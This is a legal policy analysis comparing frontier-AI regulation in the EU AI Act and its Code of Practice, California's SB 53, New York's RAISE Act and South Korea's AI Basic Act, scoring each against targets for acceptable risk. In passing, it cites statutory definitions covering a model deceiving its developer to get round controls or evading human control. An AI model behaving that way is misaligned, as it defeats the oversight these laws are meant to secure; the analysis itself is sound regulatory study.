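Article 55 places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

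The duty to mitigate is the most important one for requirement (a), because it obliges a provider to reduce a danger as well as describe it. However, Article 55 doesn't specify how far the danger must be reduced. If a provider estimates a 5 per cent chance of some disaster and reduces it to 4 per cent, it has mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but the article contains no figure for judging whether 4 per cent is low enough.

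The reporting duty has a much lower threshold. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

### The AI Office's powers and the fines

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists three main powers: the Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines.

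Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the provider's documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

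The European Commission says a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to.

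*Article 93* lets the European Commission request mitigation measures after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its general power to make providers comply covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and on representatives in the EU, but oddly omits Article 55. To obtain better mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission therefore has to complete an evaluation first or go straight to restricting the model. Recalling a model also does little if its weights are already public, since anyone may have kept a copy.

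The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a "request". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the fine may be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. The same article also allows fines for breaching the Act's relevant provisions, so Article 55 can still be enforced despite the gap in Article 93.

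### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns Article 55, which takes up less than a page, into a procedure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the Commission, and the Code was published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

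A provider that signs first writes a safety framework. It must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model and at least two weeks before release. The framework explains how the provider will test for dangers, what level of risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable.

The provider then identifies the systemic risks. The Code prescribes four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for others. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the provider runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, from conception through training to use, and the full assessment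 immediately before release.

Next the provider compares its results with risk tiers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and set before the assessment. For example, a provider that fears its model could help someone make a pathogen might start the dangerous tier at the point where novices using the model complete half the steps of a laboratory task. The provider must also allow for test errors and for safeguards that people might get round, so with a safety margin of ten percentage points it would treat the model as dangerous at 40 per cent.

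The provider chooses the tiers, the margin and the level of risk it regards as acceptable. CSET notes that stakeholders may differ in their tolerance for risk. Two signatories could get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions about release, and both could be following the Code. A provider can also revise its framework between models if it records the change and gives its reasons to the AI Office, so CSET is only partly right that fixing the criteria in advance prevents a provider from relaxing its tolerance just before a release.

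If a risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and assesses it again. The law firm BCLP lists filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and opening access in stages as examples. The Code allows the provider to release the model only once it judges all systemic risks acceptable. Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report with its analysis. It keeps monitoring the model after release and reviews its framework at least every twelve months. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

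### What force the Code has

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 whether or not they sign. The chairs who led the drafting call the Code a tool for complying with the Act, and describe its safety chapter as "a way" of doing so, in a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. A provider that signs may use the Code to demonstrate compliance. One that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

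Following the Code also does not guarantee compliance. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that contains the Omnibus, states that the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Only an official European technical standard will create one. Until such a standard exists, the Commission can find that a signatory followed every step of the Code but still mitigated too little.

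Before July 2026 the Commission could also have approved the Code and given it general validity throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed that power. Article 55 still refers to "an approved code of practice", but according to the preamble, providers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, as it did this one in August 2025. If the Commission reverses that assessment, it can write its own common rules under Article 56(9), which could include a public standard for acceptable risk. While the assessment stands, the only detailed accounts of acceptable risk are the providers' own.

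### A new model from notification to release

Suppose a developer signs the Code and plans its first model of this size, with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. By the rule of thumb, the training will take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The run will cross the EU threshold about a fifth of the way through, but the developer knows this from its plans, so the two weeks for notification start before training begins.

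| Stage | What happens | Requirement touched |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The developer notifies the Commission, which adds the model to its public list | (c): the public learns that the Act covers the model |
| Framework | The developer sets its risk tiers and forecasts when its models will reach higher ones | (a) and (b): thresholds and dates exist, but the developer chooses them |
| Training | The developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen | (c): evidence exists inside the company |
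| Full assessment | The developer estimates the risks, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | (a): the binding duty to mitigate applies |
| Release | The developer sends the AI Office its Model Report and puts the model on sale | (c): a public authority receives the evidence |
| Use | The developer reports incidents and reviews its framework; the AI Office may evaluate or restrict the model | (c) and (d): the authority can check, and the company updates its own limits |

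The developer needs no permission at any stage. The AI Office may object to the report, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the Office's response. The Code allows the developer to compare its model with a safe one already on the market, to show that the new model is similarly safe or safer. But neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to add up the risks from all the models, so a twenty-first model can pass the assessment just as the first did, even though the total risk has grown.

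### Overall target and intermediate targets

On the text as it stands, the Act receives these scores.

| Requirement | Strict reading | Loose reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) overall target | Not met | Met | A binding duty to mitigate systemic risk, with no limit on the risk that remains |
| (b) intermediate targets | Not met | Met | Duties begin on set dates and increase above the compute threshold |
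| (c) evidence of compliance | Not met | Partly met | The AI Office can check providers but need not publish what it finds |
| (d) updating | Not met | Met | Regular reviews and a power to change thresholds |

No provision of the Act limits the total risk from frontier models. Article 1 states the general aim of "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, but gives no date or quantity for it. The compute threshold is not a limit either, since it only determines which models face the extra duties.

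The Act's dates set only when duties and powers begin. Providers of new models had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act does not set a level of safety that Europe should reach by any of these dates. The EU could therefore keep to the Act's schedule, with every provider complying on time, even if the total risk doubled each year.

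The closest equivalent to a pathway is in the Code, which requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach higher risk tiers. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a heading for these estimates in its template for a safety framework. The estimates are useful warnings of when models will become more dangerous, but they do not commit anyone to keeping risk below a given level. A state's emissions targets, by contrast, commit it to reducing emissions in steps towards zero.

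On the loose reading, the Act easily meets (b). Its duties began in dated stages, and a provider above the compute threshold has the four duties in Article 55 as well as the basic documentation duties.

The loose score on (a) is a closer call. From a set date, the Act requires providers to mitigate severe risks, and its definition of systemic risk sets the threshold for which risks count. However, "significant impact" is a vague threshold, and the law doesn't specify how much remaining risk is tolerable. A stricter marker could reasonably give "partly met". But the loose reading accepts a threshold based on the severity of harm, and a duty to reduce the danger goes well beyond a duty to publish a plan.

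### Evidence for the AI Office and for the public

The Act requires providers to give the AI Office the notification, reports of serious incidents and, on request, technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results. Signatories of the Code also submit their frameworks and Model Reports. If this information is not enough, the Office can test the model.

The public is entitled to much less information than the authorities. Article 55 requires the authorities to treat the information they obtain as confidential. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, but this contains little about catastrophic risk. Under the Code, they also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

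The Commission must publish the list of models with systemic risk, its periodic reports on the Act as a whole and its assessment of whether the codes are adequate. That assessment covers whether the text of a code meets the legal duties and need not address whether anybody follows it. Article 56(6) obliges the Commission and the Board to monitor regularly whether participants achieve the code's objectives, but the Commission need not publish the results of this monitoring.

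The Omnibus makes this omission look deliberate. For some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the amended Act lets the AI Office enter the company's premises and requires the Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including company names and any penalties. The enforcement rules for the models themselves contain no such duty to publish. The EU could therefore find that a provider had broken Article 55 without having to tell the people at risk.

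On the loose reading, the Act only partly meets (c), because a public authority can check whether providers fulfil their duties but does not have to publish the results. The Act fails (c) on the strict reading, since no authority has to estimate the total risk or compare it with a limit.

### What the Act can update

The Commission can respond fastest by changing the compute threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It makes the change by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

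Changing the compute threshold affects which models the law covers, and can as easily make people less safe as safer. The class is meant for the most advanced models, so its threshold moves as the industry advances, whereas an emissions target doesn't loosen because other countries pollute more. If most new models came to exceed 10²⁵ operations, the Commission might raise the threshold to 10²⁶ to keep the class small. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then lose the presumption of systemic risk, although it would be as dangerous as before.

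The Commission can also change the criteria for designating models and the contents of the documentation, but not the four duties in Article 55. The EU would have to pass a new law to change those, unless a code or standard could make the change within the existing duties.

Article 112 sets the timetable for the European Commission's reviews of the Act. The annual review covers prohibited practices and the list of high-risk systems, but not general-purpose models. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The first review of the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029 and the next four years later. Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop an objective method for evaluating risk levels. This might have been a first step towards a target, but the method is limited to high-risk systems, prohibited practices and transparency rules.

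Four years is a long time for this technology. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in August 2025 would take about 6 × 10²³ in August 2029, a sixteenth of the threshold. The Commission could lower the threshold before the general review, and the scientific panel could alert it to a smaller model, but the Act sets no regular date for reconsidering the threshold before then.

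The Code can change more quickly. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate its revision "as appropriate", in particular as technical standards emerge. Signatories review their own frameworks at least once a year, and this is the only regular review of the level of acceptable risk. The company itself may raise or lower that level.

The Act meets (d) on the loose reading, because the Commission must review the whole law at fixed intervals, and both the Commission and the legislature can change it. It fails on the strict reading, because all these mechanisms revise scope, documentation or procedure, and the Act sets no public safety target for them to revise.

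### The Act as a legitimate choice of means

The EU could answer the strict scores by arguing that the Act is a choice of means, over which paragraph 543 of KlimaSeniorinnen gives states a wide margin of appreciation. The Act makes risk assessment and mitigation compulsory, backs them with large fines and allows the Commission to take a model off the market. Nobody has a unit for expressing a limit on AI risk, so the Act requires the companies that know the models best to assess and reduce the danger of each one, which a legislature could reasonably prefer to setting a numerical limit it cannot calculate.

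Much of the Act passes this test. How to evaluate a model, what to put in a report and how to secure a data centre are questions of means, and it would be strange for a human rights court to dictate the answers. The Act's weak point is acceptable risk, because the EU has left each company to decide in the first instance how much danger the public should have to bear. That is a question of objectives, over which states have less discretion under paragraph 543.

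Other safety regimes also rely on the operator's own analysis, but some leave the decision to a public regulator. In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil platform writes a safety case that explains how it controls the risk of a major accident, and the regulator must accept the case before the platform operates. The AI Office receives a comparable document but has no duty to accept or reject it. The delegation is not complete, because the Code creates no presumption of conformity and the Office can still overrule the provider. But it would have to do so after the fact and without any published standard for what level of safety is sufficient.

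Paragraph 570 is harder for the defence to answer. In it, the European Court of Human Rights doubted that a climate framework could be effective without quantified limits. Switzerland had argued that there was no agreed method for setting them, as the EU could argue about AI, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse. Bähr (2025), a lawyer for the Swiss applicants, reads the judgment as requiring states to develop their rules from a national carbon budget. On that reading, a state must set a quantified limit before choosing how to meet it, and a law that contains only measures omits the first step.

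However, Switzerland could work from a global carbon budget, while AI has no such total and no agreed goal like carbon neutrality. The defence would therefore probably succeed before the Court today, even though the Act fails every requirement on the strict reading.

The EU's case would be more convincing if it had at least attempted a figure, as the Court expected of Switzerland. The Act already defines risk as probability combined with severity, and signatories of the Code already estimate both for each systemic risk. The Commission could collect these estimates and publish a rough total with wide margins of error. It would first have to prescribe a common format, because the Code allows providers to express their estimates in words as well as numbers, and ratings such as "low" cannot be added together.

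## The text of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known American laws on frontier models, rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety plan and then keep to it, whereas the EU AI Act requires a provider to reduce systemic risk whatever its own safety plan says. Both American laws are state laws, since Congress has not passed a federal one, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with such a law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes that bind developers, so they have the form that paragraph 549 of KlimaSeniorinnen requires.

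### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. A new state board would have overseen these rules.

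In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, ignored how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and appointed a working group of academics and policy experts to supply the evidence. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

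Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes a version of the bill that required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the audits first among the provisions legislators had removed by September to meet opponents' concerns. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

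| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | No |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | A state board | The Attorney General | The Legislature, on official advice |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the model's compute cost, then 30 per cent | $10 million | $1 million |

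### Which developers SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The model in the EU example above, at 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would need about twice as much compute to come under SB 53, but the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model to complete tasks, the total would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

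Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little could therefore train a frontier model without writing a safety framework.

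The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would total $2 billion, twice the damage threshold, but would not count unless a court treated them as one incident.

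### What developers publish

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects listed in section 22757.12(a), including setting risk thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights from theft and managing the dangers of using its models internally. The Assembly committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk.

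A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new model by the day of its release. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in the model card that companies already tend to publish.

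Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

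### What developers tell the state

SB 53 covers some dangers that arise before release, for example when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. Chapter V of the EU's AI Act exempts models that a company never places on the market, so California requires more here than the EU does. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, but the enacted version keeps the summaries confidential.

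All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the July 2025 version of the bill counted any unauthorised access to the weights. A developer could therefore discover that criminals had copied its most capable model and have no duty under this law to report the theft if nobody had yet been injured or killed. The only near miss that clearly counts is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

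SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The September cuts removed this protection for contractors.

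Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under this clause.

### Whether California has set a target

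On its text, SB 53 receives these scores.

| Requirement | Strict reading | Loose reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) overall target | Not met | Partly met | The law defines catastrophic risk, but developers decide how far to reduce it |
| (b) intermediate targets | Not met | Partly met | The law enforces developers' own risk tiers but defines none |
| (c) evidence of compliance | Not met | Partly met | The state reviews incidents but need not check safety frameworks |
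| (d) updating | Not met | Partly met | Officials review three definitions every year but cannot change them |

SB 53 sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and no date by which the danger should fall. Section 22757.12(a)(2) leaves each developer to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

Suppose one developer's framework requires safeguards once a model can break into one in ten well-defended computer networks, and another's requires them only once it can break into one in two. If each company had a model that could break into three in ten, the first would have to add safeguards and the second could legally add none. If the first company didn't add them, the Attorney General could sue it for breaching its framework, even though its model was no more dangerous than its rival's, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

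Still, a company that has published a strict framework must follow it or face a penalty, which was not the case when frameworks were voluntary. This is why California scores "partly met" on the loose reading of (a). To meet it fully, California would need a duty to reduce catastrophic risk that applied whatever the company's framework said, as Article 55 does in the EU. SB 53's preamble says that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care, but no section of the law requires such care.

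Requirement (b) is harder to score. Developers' duties all began on 1 January 2026, and the law's later date, 1 January 2027, applies to reports by state bodies. Extra duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which does not measure how dangerous a model is. However, a framework may contain several tiers of risk, and a developer that publishes tiers has to keep to them. "Partly met" is a generous score, and a marker who wanted the law itself to define the tiers could fairly choose "not met".

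### Evidence for the public and evidence for the state

California requires developers to publish more than the EU does, including their frameworks and risk summaries. But these documents are the companies' own accounts of their safety, and under requirement (c) the evidence must come from the state.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce a similar one on whistleblower reports. The statute requires them to send these reports to the Legislature and, at least for the incident report, to the Governor, but not to publish them. Lawyers nonetheless usually describe the reports as public. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), for instance, says the Office will "begin publishing" its summaries. The public will probably see the reports, because the law does not exempt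 them from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request government records.

The public will learn little about compliance from the annual reports that California's Office of Emergency Services must publish under SB 53. The Office must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A report that the Office reviewed four incidents in a year would not identify the companies involved or show whether any of them had followed its framework. The underlying incident reports, the internal-use summaries and the whistleblower reports are all exempt from the Public Records Act. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but it gives less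 support for withholding whether a company kept its commitments.

The state's own knowledge is also incomplete. The Office must review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework or give it the power to test models. The audits would have provided part of this check from outside the company, though late and only against a protocol the company had written itself. Without them, California depends on whistleblowers and on what the Attorney General chooses to investigate. On the loose reading, California only partly meets (c).

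### Who updates what

In one of the two yearly reviews under SB 53, each large developer must review its own framework, including its risk thresholds and safeguards, and update it "as appropriate". The developer may loosen the thresholds and safeguards as well as tighten them, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and explain the change on 30 March.

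The California Department of Technology conducts the public review. Section 22757.14 requires it to advise the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law applies to. The department need not advise on what those companies must do, what counts as a catastrophic risk or how much risk is acceptable.

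The Department also cannot change the definitions. An earlier version of the bill gave the Attorney General that power, but the final version leaves every change to the Legislature, which could already amend the law without any advice. California therefore only partly meets (d) on the loose reading.

Even good advice from the Department might narrow the law, because its task is to keep the definition of "frontier model" aimed at the frontier, and the threshold may therefore rise with the industry, as the EU's may. The Legislature foresaw some of this, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

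### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the two states' bills, reports that the June version banned developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

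Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature could have answered this by defining "unreasonable risk", but it instead removed the ban on deploying models that posed such a risk and rewrote the act to follow California's SB 53. New York therefore scores "partly met", the same as California. It would probably have met requirement (a) on the loose reading if the ban had stayed, because a developer would have had to make a dangerous model safer before deploying it.

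Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the act closely follows SB 53, with some important differences. The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. The New York act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

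Where the acts differ, New York's is mostly stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the period begins once they have reason to believe one has occurred. They need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But unlike California's act, New York's has no section on whistleblowers.

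A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and large developers will fund the office. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with it. This requirement resembles the licensing that the Strasbourg court expects for dangerous activities, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, and safety is not a condition. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day.

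New York's scores differ from California's only on (d). From 1 January 2028 the office must report every year to the Governor and legislative leaders, including any updates it recommends to the act as a whole. It can also create new reporting and publication duties by regulation, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but it cannot change the compute and revenue thresholds. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold but not the four main duties. That was enough for "met" on the loose reading, so New York receives the same score. It qualifies narrowly, because the act requires recommended updates only "if any", and the office could recommend nothing for years.

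On (c), the office's power to demand more information may improve the evidence later. For now, the RAISE Act requires no audits and exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from disclosure, as SB 53 does.

### How far federal law threatens the two acts

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption. SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

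On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but an agency can sometimes override state law by regulation, though only with power that Congress has given it. Because of the order, the states may still have to spend time and money defending their laws in court.

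Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and created federal duties for frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares those duties with the state laws. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, describes the revised bill's pre-emption as narrower than the draft's.

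The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Federal law could therefore restore the audits California dropped and improve the evidence required by (c), even if it displaced part of SB 53. A federal law that pre-empted state laws without replacing them would weaken that evidence and leave a gap like the one Swiss voters left when they rejected a new climate act in 2021.

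By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither kind of law. SB 53 was in force, and the RAISE Act was due to apply within weeks. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differences between states to survive the midterm elections but think the new Congress could adopt a federal standard. Pre-emption is therefore a real risk to both acts from 2027, but it has so far removed no duty from either.

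### Disclosure before targets

Supporters of these laws argue that disclosure has to come first because nobody yet has the evidence to set a target. California's working group compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. Developers know the most about their own models, so lawmakers need their information to set sensible limits. In the American Enterprise Institute's report, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

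The Assembly committee based the same argument on what the International AI Safety Report calls an evidence dilemma. Safeguards adopted on limited evidence may prove useless, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late for them to work. Requiring disclosure imposes little burden in the meantime. It also fits paragraph 539 of KlimaSeniorinnen, under which a state needs studies of a danger but can act without complete data.

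Switzerland similarly argued that no established method existed for setting a national carbon budget, and the Court was not persuaded. But scientists had already estimated a global total, and the dispute was about how to divide it. California has no such total to work from, so it has a better excuse than Switzerland had for not setting a number now.

California has a weaker excuse for not attempting the kind of estimate the Court expected from Switzerland. If disclosure is the first step towards a target, the law should make somebody responsible for the next step. Yet no official has to combine the developers' assessments, estimate the total risk or advise the Legislature on how much is acceptable. The Department of Technology will study the evidence every year, but only to decide whom the law should cover.

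The disclosures may also be poorly suited to estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. The Legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but let each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so results from different companies cannot be compared or added up. The incident rules mostly require reports only after someone has died or been injured. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a state that wanted to estimate the risk before a catastrophe happened would similarly need reports of stolen weights and failed controls even when nobody was hurt.

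California could roughly estimate the risk by asking every large developer for the yearly probability that its models will cause a catastrophe, as SB 53 already defines it. If five developers each gave a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent, and their accidents were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be between about 0.5 and 5 per cent a year. Developers would have an interest in keeping their estimates low, but the state could publish the figure, test it and try to reduce the risk.

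## The AI laws of South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest of the three to the EU's approach, because it requires developers of the most powerful systems to reduce risk. Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no such duty and no penalties. China has binding rules and enforces them, but they mainly control what AI services show the public.

### South Korea's safety duties

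South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how lawmakers modelled the law on the EU AI Act but made it less strict. Park is a law professor in Seoul and a member of the presidential council on AI strategy.

Under the safety duties in Article 32, a company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A presidential decree limits these duties to AI systems that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

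It is unclear whether any system passes all three tests. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, did, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But Park cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in 2025. The government can be right only if those projections are wrong or the models fail another test, and the other two tests are vague enough to exclude almost any model. Park also wants Korea to reconsider the compute threshold, because newer models owe much of their ability to the computing they do while answering, which a training total leaves out.

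Under a draft of the ministry's safety notice, summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, companies would report within three months of learning that the duties apply to them, within one month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. After that they would report every year.

The ministry can order a company to correct a breach or suspend a service. If the company ignores the order, the fine is at most 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue about $600 million, which is 30,000 times as much. Because Korea's fine is so small, the suspension order is the stronger deterrent there.

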